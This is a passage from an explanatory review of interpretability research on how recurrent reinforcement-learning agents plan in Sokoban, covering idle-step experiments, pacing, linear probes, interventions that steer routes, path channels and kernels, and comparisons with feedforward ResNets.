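Bush and colleagues found the same benefit in their own DRC(3,3). They also tested DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9), which balance layers and repeats differently. Five idle steps give each of these two networks 45 extra layer updates. DRC(9,1) solved 5.3% more medium levels, but DRC(1,9) solved only 0.8% more, which could easily be chance. Extra computation evidently helps only if the network has learned a computation that is useful to repeat.

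### What changes when the agent has more time

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, trained and released its own DRC(3,3). *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024) reports that this agent solved 76.6% of 50,000 medium-difficulty levels without idle steps and 81.3% with six. More than six idle steps brought no further improvement.

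Six idle steps improved the agent's performance overall but worsened it on some levels. The agent solved 6.9% of levels that it had previously failed, but failed 2.2% that it had previously solved. It also finished 19% of levels with a higher return than before, and 5% with a lower one.

The agent tended to need more idle steps on levels whose shortest solutions were longer. The researchers found these solutions with A*, a standard search algorithm, and recorded how many positions it examined. That number was only weakly related to the number of idle steps the agent needed. If the agent is searching, it probably doesn't search the way A* does.

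In one level, the agent without extra time pushed a convenient box first, which made it impossible to bring another box to its target. With six idle steps, it pushed the boxes in an order that worked. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Pacing Outside the Box*, conjecture that this is typical, and that extra time helps the agent avoid moves that look good at first but leave a box stuck. On levels that the agent solved only with idle steps, it placed the first three boxes later with the idle steps than without them. It placed the fourth box sooner, but that comparison means little because an agent that fails a level has seldom placed a fourth box.

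Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that training may leave an agent this hasty because acting quickly can earn more reward. The penalty for each step is 0.1 in their version, ten times as large as in the original, and discounting shrinks later rewards. Suppose an agent either solves a level in 30 moves or runs out of time after about 105. Leaving aside the rewards for single boxes, success is worth 2.1 and failure −3.2. Thinking for four more steps lowers the value of success to 1.5, so it is worthwhile only if it greatly raises the agent's chance of success, for example from 80% to more than 91%. On most levels it is better to start at once and accept a few failures.

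### Pacing

The FAR.AI agent sometimes walked around without touching a box and came back to where it had been. In one level it went back and forth between the same few squares before pushing anything. When the researchers gave it six idle steps, it walked straight to the first box and then solved the level the same way.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this behaviour pacing and suspected that it gave the agent more time for computation. On the medium levels, they counted 13,702 cycles in which the agent returned to an earlier position without moving any boxes. Most began within the first five steps, when a wrong push can do the most damage. Adding six idle steps at the start removed about 75% of these early cycles. DRC(1,1) also paced, and idle steps removed about 60% of its cycles.

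When the agent was about to start an $n$-step cycle, they also tried making it stand still for $n$ steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves for at least 30 steps as it would have made after the cycle. In 82% of cases, it didn't begin another cycle in the next $n$ steps. So the agent usually needed the time the cycle took rather than the movement.

But an agent could also walk in a circle because it is wavering between routes. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues designed a simple level with a single box next to its target and two equally good paths for the agent. The agent took three steps to the right, came back and went left. This counts as a cycle, but it looks more like switching routes than taking extra time to plan. Idle steps would also remove such cycles if they gave the network time to settle on one route before the agent moved.

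### Does training reward the delay?

To distinguish stalling from wavering, the researchers trained new agents that could stand still. The original agent had no such action, so it could gain time only by moving. The penalty for a move was always 0.1, while the penalty for standing still was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, depending on the agent. An agent that paces to gain time should switch to standing still when that carries a smaller penalty, while an agent that paces because it wavers has no reason to switch.

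The agents did stand still more often when the penalty for it was smaller. The total time they spent cycling and standing still stayed roughly constant, so standing still had largely replaced cycling. Some cycles remained, and these may have been accidental.

Agents may also have stood still to lose less reward. Hanna and Corrado exclude negative rewards from their theory of thinking because an agent might otherwise "think" only to put off a penalty. In this experiment, an agent that expected to fail could lose less reward by standing still until time ran out. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues reduced this problem by ignoring everything after the agent placed its last box in a level. And if agents had mainly been trying to limit lost reward, they should have spent more time standing still when doing so lost them less, but they didn't.

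The experiment is good evidence that training can favour delay, but it does not isolate how much the delay helps. The agents' success rates on medium levels ranged from about 60% to 70%, a larger difference than the total benefit of idle steps in the original agent, so the agents must have differed in more than how they delayed.

Hanna and Corrado's theory applies more directly to pacing than to the repeated updates inside a DRC, because only pacing takes the place of a useful move. The theory implies that such delays should fade as the agent learns to act well immediately.

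The FAR.AI agent's training history is broadly consistent with this. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues measured the benefit of eight idle steps at many points during two billion steps of training. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps. It grew slightly until about 200 million, then levelled off on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones.

The decline may have occurred because the agent learned to solve medium levels with less thought. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues add that the agent may have learned when to pace, so that forced idle steps gave it time it would have taken anyway. As training continues, the agent should pace less on medium levels if it needs less thought, but more if it has learned to make its own time. Counting cycles at each stage of training could help decide between these explanations.

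### More planning, or a better reading of the board?

The benefit of extra time shows that the agent has more computation to do, but that computation may not be planning. The extra updates may only extract more complex features from the image, as extra layers would in a feedforward network. These features might include that a box can never leave the wall or that a passage must stay clear. A fixed rule could then use them to choose a move without the network considering a sequence of actions.

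This explanation accounts for a surprising amount of the evidence. Information about distant squares takes several updates to spread across the board, so idle steps would help until the agent's description of the board was complete. Levels with long solutions would need more idle steps because the relevant squares are further apart. An agent with an incomplete description would make more irreversible mistakes, so training might teach it to delay its first push.

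A more recent experiment confirms that carrying state from move to move can replace layers. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained DRC-like agents on Sokoban with one pass through the layers per move. Some agents carried their state between moves and others didn't, but all used about the same amount of computation per move. The agents that carried state did better and needed only two to four layers to reach their best scores, while the others kept improving with more layers.

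LSTM layers might favour agents that carry state, so Anokhin and colleagues repeated the comparison with simpler layers. The agents then differed only in whether the last layer at one step connected to the first layer at the next, and those with this connection again needed fewer layers. The researchers also tried to decode future moves from the activity of a two-layer and a four-layer network, which played almost equally well. At the start of a level, they could decode more moves from the four-layer network, but the difference disappeared within a few steps.

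These results support the objection's claim that extra steps serve the same function as extra layers, but not its claim that the resulting computation isn't planning. A deep feedforward network might plan within a single step, in which case a recurrent network that imitates one over several steps would be planning too.

Reading a board and planning on it are also harder to tell apart than the objection suggests. Suppose a network labels each square next to a target with a 1, each unlabelled neighbour of those squares with a 2, and so on outwards. The labels describe the board, and the agent can reach a target by always stepping to a lower number. But each label is also a prediction of how many steps it will take to get from that square to the nearest target, and the procedure is a standard way of finding shortest paths. Whether it meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning depends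 on whether the spreading labels count as possible courses of action that the network evaluates.

Extra time helps the agent on only some larger puzzles. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues replaced the network's final layers, which accept only boards of the original size, with simple read-outs that work on any board. The agent then solved one large level only after 128 idle steps, far more than it needed in ordinary levels. But it solved another with up to 16 idle steps and failed it with 32 or more. On boards with one long zigzag passage, it succeeded at every size up to 15 by 15 and failed at 16 by 16 and above, however long it waited. A general search program would only need more time for the larger boards, so the network hasn't learned a fully general search. It might have learned a limited search that fails over long distances, but a process that spreads features across the board could fail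 in the same way.

Behavioural tests show that the DRC agent continues a calculation from step to step, and that in many levels it delays acting until the calculation has progressed. These tests rule out the simpler accounts that it computes each move afresh from the image or uses its state only to store hidden facts. But researchers can't tell from its moves whether the calculation compares possible futures, because a good enough set of features and rules could produce the same moves. To find out, they have to examine the recurrent state during the idle steps for routes that the network extends, revises and sometimes abandons, as Bush and colleagues set out to do.

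## Does the recurrent state contain a plan that drives the agent's actions?

The DRC's memory has the same layout as the Sokoban board, so researchers can look for planned routes in the matching positions. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) that solves 97.3% of new levels. They then tested whether its recurrent state contained a plan, whether that plan developed as if the network were searching for a solution, and whether changing the plan changed the agent's actions.

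### An arrow on every square

They looked for two kinds of information about each square of the board. The *agent approach direction* is the side from which the agent will next enter the square. The *box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after an episode had ended. When drawn as arrows, the agent approach directions trace the agent's future path, and the box push directions trace the routes of the boxes.

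A linear probe tried to read these arrows from the recurrent state. For each square, a layer of the DRC has 32 memory cells, whose contents form a list of numbers $g$. The probe has a list of 32 weights $w_k$ for each of the five values, which makes 160 parameters, and computes a score

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

for each value. The highest score is its answer. A probe this small can't work out a route across the board. It sees the memory for one square and can only add up 32 weighted numbers, so if it gives the right answer, the network must already have done the work.

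Most squares have the value "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score. For each value, F1 combines the share of the probe's answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The macro score is the unweighted average of F1 over the five values, and a perfect probe scores 1. For comparison, they trained similar probes on the raw board. The ranges below cover the network's three layers.

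| What the probe sees | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Recurrent state, one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Raw board, 3 by 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Recurrent state, 3 by 3 squares | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |

The one-square raw probe is a weak baseline because its only input is whether its square holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent. Widening the probe to include neighbouring squares doubles the score on the raw board but adds little on the recurrent state, so the network seems to store each square's arrow at the matching position in its memory.

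A plan could also be a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". The researchers tested this with much larger probes, which had 10,240 parameters and took the memory for the whole board as input. These probes predicted the agent's action one to ten steps ahead only a little better than probes trained on the raw board. The network apparently stores where things will go but little direct information about when they will go there.

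### A map that improves while the agent waits

Arrows that match the agent's future moves could still be a forecast of its habits. To see how the arrows developed, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra updates, and read the arrows after each update. Over the 15 updates, both kinds of arrow more closely matched what the agent later did, as measured by F1 score.

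In individual levels, the arrows tended to form chains, and several chains could grow during the same update. Some grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target until the two met, which computer scientists call *bidirectional search*. This suits Sokoban, where the start and end of each route are visible from the beginning.

If the network extends routes square by square, longer routes should take more updates. Specially designed levels test this. A box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and the other box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns an immediate reward but permanently blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half the levels with no idle steps when the corridor length was 2, but needed two idle steps to do so at length 10 and three at length 14. In the examples shown, a chain of arrows extended back along the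 corridor from the far end. When it reached the mouth, the arrows at the near box changed, and the agent pushed that box out of the way.

This is a better test than the average F1 score because the researchers could predict the order of difficulty from the proposed mechanism. But a network that only spread the signal "this corridor must stay open" would show the same delay.

Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, and trained new probes on each copy. Copies with more readable arrows gained more from five idle steps on 1,000 medium-difficulty levels. This fits the idea that the agent uses idle time to improve its plan. But almost everything about a network improves early in training, so two abilities that don't depend on each other could show the same correlation, which makes it weaker evidence than the results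 of changing the arrows.

### Writing a different route into memory

To make the network represent value $k$ at a square, Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights for that value to the memory at that square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The probe's score for $k$ then rises by $w_k \cdot w_k$, which is always positive. If the network uses the same pattern of numbers as the probe, it should act as if it had planned that arrow itself.

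The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent would normally choose the short one. In some levels, the agent had to take one of the routes to reach the part of the board with the boxes, and in others, a box had to be moved along one of them. At every step, the researchers added the pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also wrote a single arrow at the start of the long route and kept renewing it until the agent or box made that first move. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

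There were 200 levels of each type. As a control, the researchers added random patterns of similar size. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five trained probes or five random probes, with the standard deviation for the random probes in brackets.

| Layer changed | Agent routes, probe's pattern | Agent routes, random pattern | Box routes, probe's pattern | Box routes, random pattern |
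|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 (32.7) | 56.2 | 31.5 (13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 (36.8) | 72.7 | 30.9 (25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 (37.9) | 80.6 | 4.1 (5.4) |

The probes' patterns work far better than random ones in most of these comparisons, so the arrows influence the agent. But random patterns also worked surprisingly often, and their results varied enormously. Any strong disturbance along the short route may make the agent avoid it, which leaves only the long route in these levels. The clearest result is for box routes in the third layer, where the probe's pattern worked four times out of five and random patterns almost never worked. The first-layer result for boxes is much less convincing.

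The 200 levels are also less varied than the number suggests, because they consist of 25 designs, each in eight rotations and reflections. When the researchers left out the "never" patterns, success fell, especially for the agent's own routes. The steering there evidently came more from closing the short route with these patterns than from the arrow on the long one. But the researchers had written only the first arrow of the long route, and in the examples they show, the network produced the remaining arrows itself within four steps.

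Another, less well-known experiment bears more directly on planning. Bush and colleagues made 200 more levels with a corridor that the agent could carelessly block. Without idle steps for extra computation, the agent solved none of them. The researchers then wrote one agent arrow into the second layer, on the target square at the corridor's mouth. The arrow meant that the agent would later step onto that square on its way into the corridor. They wrote nothing at the box. With this change, the agent solved many of the levels, still without idle steps.

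The arrow changed the push even though it described a move that would come after it. An agent would respond this way if its present choice had to fit its later moves, but would have no obvious reason to if it only reacted to features of the board. Writing the arrow at the box instead worked well in the third layer, but in the second it worked no better than writing random patterns. The researchers suggest that the network detects conflicts between parts of its plan in or just after the second layer, and settles the boxes' routes in the third.

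### Predictions 50 steps ahead

Bush and colleagues intervened on levels they had built for the purpose. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a harsher test on the FAR.AI agent, the one that paces. The team trained similar probes on the hardest standard levels and left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. The box probe had an F1 score of 86.4% and the agent probe 72.3%. The box probe still predicted at least 90% of pushes correctly 50 steps ahead. A typical training solution takes only 30 moves, so the plan often extends across most of the game.

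Their intervention changes the memory $h$ as little as possible while raising the probe's score for the chosen direction to a set level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)$$

Here $p$ is the probe's list of weights for that direction. The researchers also set the scores for the other directions to zero. They made these changes at thousands of ordinary moments in hard levels and checked whether the agent's next move changed as intended.

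The requested direction worked in 49.3% of cases for boxes and only 7.1% for the agent's own path. Many of the requested pushes would have ruined the level, so Taufeeque and colleagues also counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. By that measure, the success rates were 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent's path.

These figures are lower than those of Bush and colleagues, but the interventions were different. In the two-route levels, the agent could take the new route and still win. In the hard levels, the researchers tried to change the plan arbitrarily at a single square, while the arrows on all the other squares still belonged to the old plan. The agent tended not to push a box against a wall if the box would have to come off that wall later to reach its target. When the researchers stopped intervening, the agent usually formed a better plan and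 followed it.

Such resistance makes the intervention less successful, but it is expected of a planner. If the arrows were simply commands, the agent would carry out a disastrous one as readily as any other. Instead, the network keeps recalculating the arrows from the board, and one that fits with nothing else tends to disappear. The weak result for the agent's own path suggests that the network plans the boxes' routes first and largely derives the agent's steps from them.

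### Path channels

A probe shows that information is present, but not how the network produced it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, therefore examined the weights of the same FAR.AI network, and found they could read the plan without probes. The network's output memory has 96 *channels*, 32 in each layer, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square. Many channels have a simple meaning. One, for instance, is active on the squares from which a box will move right.

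The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand. They classed 59 as *path channels*: 20 for the boxes' routes, 10 for the agent's route and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight mark objects such as targets, eight represent the agent's next action and 21 have no clear meaning.

To test this classification, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous time step, but let the network recompute those channels from the observation. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Since the first group is larger, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which reduced it by 41.3%. Of the experiments on this network, this one shows most directly that memory matters for the plan, because the agent could still see the whole board and lost only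 the results of its earlier calculation.

Another test shows that the DRC mostly keeps its plan by rewriting it at every update, unlike an LSTM in the corridor task, which can hold the stored bit unchanged in a protected cell. When the researchers replaced the contents of the DRC's cells with their average at the start of every step, the agent solved 21.3% fewer levels. When they did the same to the output memory, where the path channels are, it solved none.

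The network has separate channels for the near and the distant future. Suppose the agent has to push one box right across a square and later push another box down across it. A single arrow can't represent both pushes. The network keeps the later push in a long-term channel, which covers roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. Once the first box has passed, the later push moves into a short-term channel, where it can affect the agent's next actions.

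The path from plan to action is also fairly clear. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, so the network copies the box's downward arrows into an agent channel, shifted up by one square. Other channels pick out the arrow at the agent's current position and spread it across the grid. The final layers then turn it into a move. Changing these channels controlled the next action in about 99% of cases. Changing the box channels did so in 86.3%, slightly more than the best-case figure for the earlier box probe.

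### How a path grows and dies

The DRC updates each channel with *kernels*, small grids of weights that determine how much each square's value contributes to its neighbours. Because the channels are interpretable, the kernels between them are too.

Kernels that detect objects place the first arrows beside boxes and targets. *Plan extension kernels* then extend the path from these arrows. A forward kernel for "push right" passes each arrow's value to the square on its right, where the box would land. A backward kernel passes it to the square on the left, from which a box could have come. Other kernels pass values between directions, so a path can turn, but they are weaker, so the path tends to continue in a straight line.

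Paths stop extending because kernels that detect walls, boxes and targets contribute negative values, which cancel arrows that would run past a target or into an obstacle. The kernels that build a path also spread negative values along it, so a path that ends at a wall weakens from the wall backwards. The short-term arrows for different directions on the same square suppress each other until only the strongest remains, in what the researchers call a *winner-takes-all* mechanism.

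A small board shows how these parts work together. The box starts on A, the target is T, dots are floor, and hash signs are walls.

```
.  .  .  .  #
.  A  B  C  #
.  D  #  #  #
.  E  #  #  #
.  T  #  #  #
```

The agent could push the box right, through B to C, where it would hit the wall. The solution is to push it down three times, from A, D and E. The numbers below are invented and much simpler than the network's real weights.

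The box gives two arrows at A, one pointing right and one down, a starting value of 1. The target gives the downward arrow at E a starting value of 1, because a push from there would put the box on T. The wall beside C has a fixed value of −2 in the "right" channel. At each update, an arrow's new value is its starting value plus half the sum of the values just before and just after it on the same route. The first update gives the right-pointing arrow at B a value of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0) = 0.5$ and the one at C a value of $\tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 2) = -1$.

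| Update | Right at A | Right at B | Right at C | Down at A | Down at D | Down at E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0 | −0.75 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.38 | −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

After one update, the two arrows at A are still equal, but the forward path from the box and the backward path from the target have met at D and reinforce each other from then on. On the other route, an arrow has appeared at B, but the negative value from the wall removes it at the second update. By then, "down" at A has a value of 1.5 and "right" has a value of 1.25. The winner-takes-all step sets "right" to zero before the third update, and the whole right-hand route disappears.

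Something similar happened in a real case on a 20 by 20 board. A path growing backwards from the target went straight at a junction, turned a corner and ran into a wall. Negative values then travelled back along it to the junction, and a path in the other direction replaced it and reached the box. Forcing the values at the wall to be positive made the network draw a route straight through the wall.

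The mechanism also explains why extra time didn't help this agent on the larger zigzag boards. The values in the path channels fade as a path gets longer, and the learned weights were only just strong enough for small boards. Multiplying the kernels that update the recurrent state by 1.2, with no further training, let the agent solve zigzag boards up to 25 by 25. With a larger factor, the plan could get stuck in loops.

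In both the small board and the network, the kernels encode how boxes move. The kernels are weights, so they stay the same in every level, while the recurrent state holds the plan for the current level. By encoding where a push will send a box, the kernels supply part of what a world model needs for planning, even though nobody trained the network to predict the next board.

### Does the network evaluate its plans?

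Bush and colleagues' definition of planning has three parts, and the evidence is strongest for the plan's influence on action. That evidence is causal and comes from two separately trained networks. The evidence that the agent forms plans is nearly as strong, because the arrows form connected routes, develop over several updates, and make the agent play worse when researchers erase them.

Evaluation is harder to establish. Bush and colleagues rely mainly on examples. In one level, the arrows first lead a box down a corridor that it would block, then switch to a longer route. In another, two boxes head for the same target until one changes course. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route mid-game, the network found a way round in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network used it in three of five examples. They built these levels by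 hand and chose which to show, so the examples establish that such revisions happen but not how often.

In their work on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues tested one kind of evaluation more systematically. They searched 512 levels for moments when an arrow lost more than half its strength just after a neighbouring value had turned negative. They then made that neighbouring value positive, which prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. A lower figure is expected for short-term channels, because their arrows also turn negative when they lose to a competing direction. So the network drops routes *because* they run into obstacles, which is a simple form of evaluation by predicted consequences.

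The network doesn't seem to estimate how good each route is. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) looked for a representation of each plan's value and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by generating several plans and picking the one with the highest predicted value. The later work partly revises this conclusion. It found rival routes that were active at the same time and a mechanism that chose between them, though that mechanism works more like a race than a comparison of rewards.

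In one experiment, researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. Each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one, although every extra move reduces the reward. When the long route needed three more squares and the short one needed two, the network chose the short one. Normally all routes start from nothing and grow at the same speed, so the shortest tends to reach the target first, and the agent takes short routes without measuring their length.

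This probably counts as planning under Bush and colleagues' definition. The network represents alternative sequences of pushes, extends them according to where each push would send the box, discards those that fail and acts on the one that remains. It is also less likely that the network is only spreading descriptive labels across the board, the worry raised earlier, because its labels stand for actions and changing them changes what the agent does. Someone who requires a planner to estimate the total reward of each option before choosing could still reasonably say this isn't planning.

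Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a *mesa-optimizer*, a term from AI safety for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They treat the strength of a path as a rough learned value, though they acknowledge that it ignores the penalty for each step. The description is defensible, but the agent's goal is little more than connecting boxes to targets.

### How much of the agent this explains

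The researchers explain how the agent builds a route for a single box much better than they explain how it plays the game as a whole. Besides leaving 21 channels unlabeled, they can't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, which it sometimes does to save steps. They also can't explain why a trivial change, such as moving the agent by one square, can lead it to choose a different and sometimes worse plan. This gap is substantial because order matters a great deal in Sokoban.

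The findings have held up well within the game. The path-channels team trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from different random starting points and found path channels and extension kernels in all of them, along with signs of the winner-takes-all mechanism. Bush and colleagues could also read and change the arrows in a DRC(1,9) and a DRC(9,1). The DRC(9,1) makes only one update per move, so repeated updates within a step aren't essential. The same arrows appeared in a deep feedforward network, so a plan of this kind doesn't require recurrent state.

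AI systems have repeated part of the analysis. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it formed plans. The agents had no access to the web or the original results. Du and Chung had divided Bush and colleagues' paper into 11 findings, and the teams recovered an average of 8.33 of them. They did best at finding readable plans and less well at changing them, and they missed the bidirectional search. This is a useful check on the analysis but not an entirely independent one, because Chung is an author of both papers and the language models may have encountered the 2025 paper in training. Recall seems unlikely to be the main explanation, however, because other systems built on some of the same models recovered less than a fifth of the findings.

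It is much less clear how far the result extends beyond Sokoban. The game is an unusually favourable case because it has a small grid, fixed rules, visible goals and effects that spread from square to square. The DRC's structure matches that grid, so it needs to learn relatively little to represent routes across the board. A flat LSTM, or an agent in a less orderly environment, might solve the problem differently.

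The one test in a different game used Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a random 13 by 13 maze while ghosts chase it. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on it and first looked for the same agent arrows as in Sokoban, with little success. After some experimentation, they trained a probe that could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. The decoded squares tended to form connected paths, often towards a power pill or a ghost that the agent could eat. Large parts of these paths changed during the game.

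That would be a sensible way to plan in a game where the ghosts keep moving and a complete route would soon be out of date. But the researchers chose the 16-step version only after their first choice had failed. They also didn't intervene on the paths to see whether the agent would follow different ones, so the Mini PacMan paths could still be either plans or forecasts.

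## Can a deep feedforward network plan as well as a recurrent one?

Bush and colleagues found planned routes in a feedforward network as well as in the DRC, so an agent can form a plan without carrying anything from one move to the next. But a feedforward network has to do the whole calculation within one time step and start again at the next. How much this limits its planning depends on how long the calculation is and how many layers the network has.

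### How layers can replace updates

A DRC applies the same update $f_\theta$ several times while the board $i$ stays the same. A feedforward network with $K$ layers, each of which also receives the board, computes

$$x_k = f_{\theta_k}(x_{k-1},\, i), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K$$

If all the layers have the same weights $\theta$, this is the same calculation as $K$ updates from a blank state. The layers can also have different weights, so within one time step the feedforward network can do everything that $K$ updates can do, and more, but it has $K$ sets of weights to learn instead of one.

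Unlike a feedforward network, a recurrent network can continue an unfinished plan at the next time step. Suppose a route grows by one square per update or layer and has to cross 20 squares. A recurrent network with nine updates per step finishes the route during its third step. A feedforward network with nine layers plans nine squares, discards the result, and starts over at the next step, so it never finishes, even if the agent stands still. A feedforward network with 20 layers finishes before the first move but repeats the work before every later move, including the easy ones.

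Taking actions helps the shallow network somewhat, because each good push leaves a shorter problem and the board records some of the agent's progress. But the agent has to choose its first pushes when the remaining problem is longest, and in Sokoban it may be unable to undo them.

The value iteration network (VIN) is a feedforward network designed to plan within a single step. It estimates a reward for each square, then repeatedly recalculates each square's value from the values of its neighbours, as a standard planning algorithm does. Guez and colleagues tested it on 32 by 32 grids with random obstacles. After a million training steps, it solved 80% of the grids, compared with 30% for DRC(3,3) and 3% for a plain convolutional network. After ten million steps, VIN solved 97%, DRC(3,3) 99% and the convolutional network 90%. In Sokoban, however, VIN solved only 56% of levels after a billion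 steps. Its built-in algorithm suits moving between neighbouring squares, but may suit pushing boxes much less well.

### Sokoban scores after short and long training

Guez and colleagues also trained a residual network (ResNet) on Sokoban. A ResNet is a deep feedforward network in which each block adds its output to its input, which makes many layers easier to train. The table gives the percentage of ordinary test levels that each network solved.

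| Network | Carries state between moves | Keeps the layout of the board | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | yes | yes | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet | no | yes | 14 | 96 |
| Plain convolutional network | no | yes | 25 | 92 |
| Flat LSTM | yes | no | 5 | 74 |

After 20 million steps, the DRC solved more than three times as many levels as either feedforward network. After a billion, it was only three percentage points ahead of the ResNet. An experimenter comparing these two networks could therefore conclude that memory is essential or that it hardly matters, depending on when training stopped. The DRC had a similar early lead in Boxworld, a puzzle about opening locked boxes with coloured keys. After 200 million steps, it succeeded about 80% of the time and the best ResNet about 50%.

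The final gap in Sokoban looks small partly because neither network had much room left to improve. Taufeeque and colleagues trained both designs for twice as long and also tested them on medium-difficulty levels. These are the percentages solved by the two networks they selected for their analysis:

| Training steps | Ordinary levels, ResNet | Ordinary levels, DRC(3,3) | Medium levels, ResNet | Medium levels, DRC(3,3) |
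|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8 | 95.4 | 18.6 | 47.9 |
| 500 million | 93.1 | 97.9 | 39.7 | 66.6 |
| 1 billion | 95.4 | 99.2 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| 2 billion | 97.9 | 99.3 | 59.4 | 76.6 |

The gap shrank to 1.4 points on ordinary levels but was still 17 points on medium levels. The medium levels may exaggerate the DRC's advantage, because Guez and colleagues chose ones that a small network with no state carried between moves had failed to solve. The ResNet was also still catching up on medium levels, where it gained 9.4 points in the second billion steps, compared with 6.2 for the DRC.

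These comparisons don't isolate the effect of memory, because the ResNet also differs from the DRC in other ways. It has no gates and more than twice as many weights, 3.07 million against 1.29 million. (The 2019 paper lists 52.6 million for the ResNet, but the original team told Taufeeque and colleagues that some of the paper's figures were typos.) The DRC also uses each layer's weights three times per move, so it has fewer weights to learn for the same number of updates. This could explain part of its early lead even if it carried nothing forward.

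In two other comparisons, the network with more separate layers started more slowly but finished ahead, which fits this explanation. The ResNet, with 27 convolutional layers, was behind the nine-layer plain convolutional network after 20 million steps but ahead after a billion. Guez and colleagues also trained DRC(9,1) and DRC(3,3) directly on medium levels. DRC(9,1) learned more slowly at first but overtook DRC(3,3), reaching 94% against 91.5% after a billion steps. Both networks carry state and make nine layer updates per move, so the difference can't come from having memory.

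The flat LSTM's result shows why recurrent networks shouldn't be treated as a single category. This network carried state and repeated its updates three times per move, yet it did worst of the four. It compresses the board into a list of 200 numbers before passing it to the memory, so it can't store a route at positions that match the squares. It also lacks the main advantage of convolution, that a rule learned at one square, such as what happens when the agent pushes a box towards a wall, applies at every other square. In a comparison of only the flat LSTM and the ResNet, the network with memory would have done much worse because of how its memory was laid out.

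### Plans inside ResNets

Feedforward networks could reach similar scores by a different method, without forming plans. Bush and colleagues trained a simple ResNet with 24 blocks for 250 million steps and read its activity with the same kind of linear probe they had used on the DRC. The probe's predictions of the boxes' future routes improved up to about the tenth block, and its predictions of the agent's own route improved up to about the sixteenth. The network therefore seems to work out the boxes' routes before the agent's.

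DRC(9,1) calculates the routes in the same order, with box routes clearest in layers six to eight and agent routes clearest in the last two. This order doesn't seem to depend on whether the network carries state.

Bush and colleagues also drew the ResNet's box routes block by block at the start of four levels. In two of them, the network had a complete solution by the tenth block. In one of these two, the routes for both boxes on the left at first led to the same target, and a later block redirected one of them. The DRC makes similar revisions over several updates, but the ResNet made this one within a single time step.

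The evidence that these routes control the ResNet's moves is less clear. When Bush and colleagues wrote new arrows into the network to steer the agent along a longer route, the change worked best in the first block, although the arrows were easier to read in later ones. They also had to make the added pattern four times as strong as the probe's own weights. They suggest that the first block drafts a plan that later blocks refine. But a strong change that early might instead act like a change to the picture of the board, such as a false wall across the short route, which would also send the agent the long way round. Bush and colleagues call these results preliminary.

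Taufeeque and colleagues could decode routes from their own ResNet. A probe on all the layers together predicted the directions of future pushes with an F1 score of 84.5%, and was correct about 80% of the time for pushes 50 steps ahead. Probes on single layers scored at most 63.9%, so different layers may hold different parts of the plan. The larger probe may also be computing part of the route itself, since it combines 1,024 numbers for each square.

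They also found that the DRC's routes improved over the first few steps of a level, while the ResNet's didn't, because a feedforward network has to compute them afresh at each step. However, the researchers report no intervention on the ResNet, so its routes could be forecasts of what the agent usually does.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The best-known evidence of look-ahead in a feedforward network comes from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines this network with a search program, but they used the network alone. The network is a transformer in which every square can exchange information with every other square in each of the 15 layers. It takes in one position and gives a probability for each legal move.

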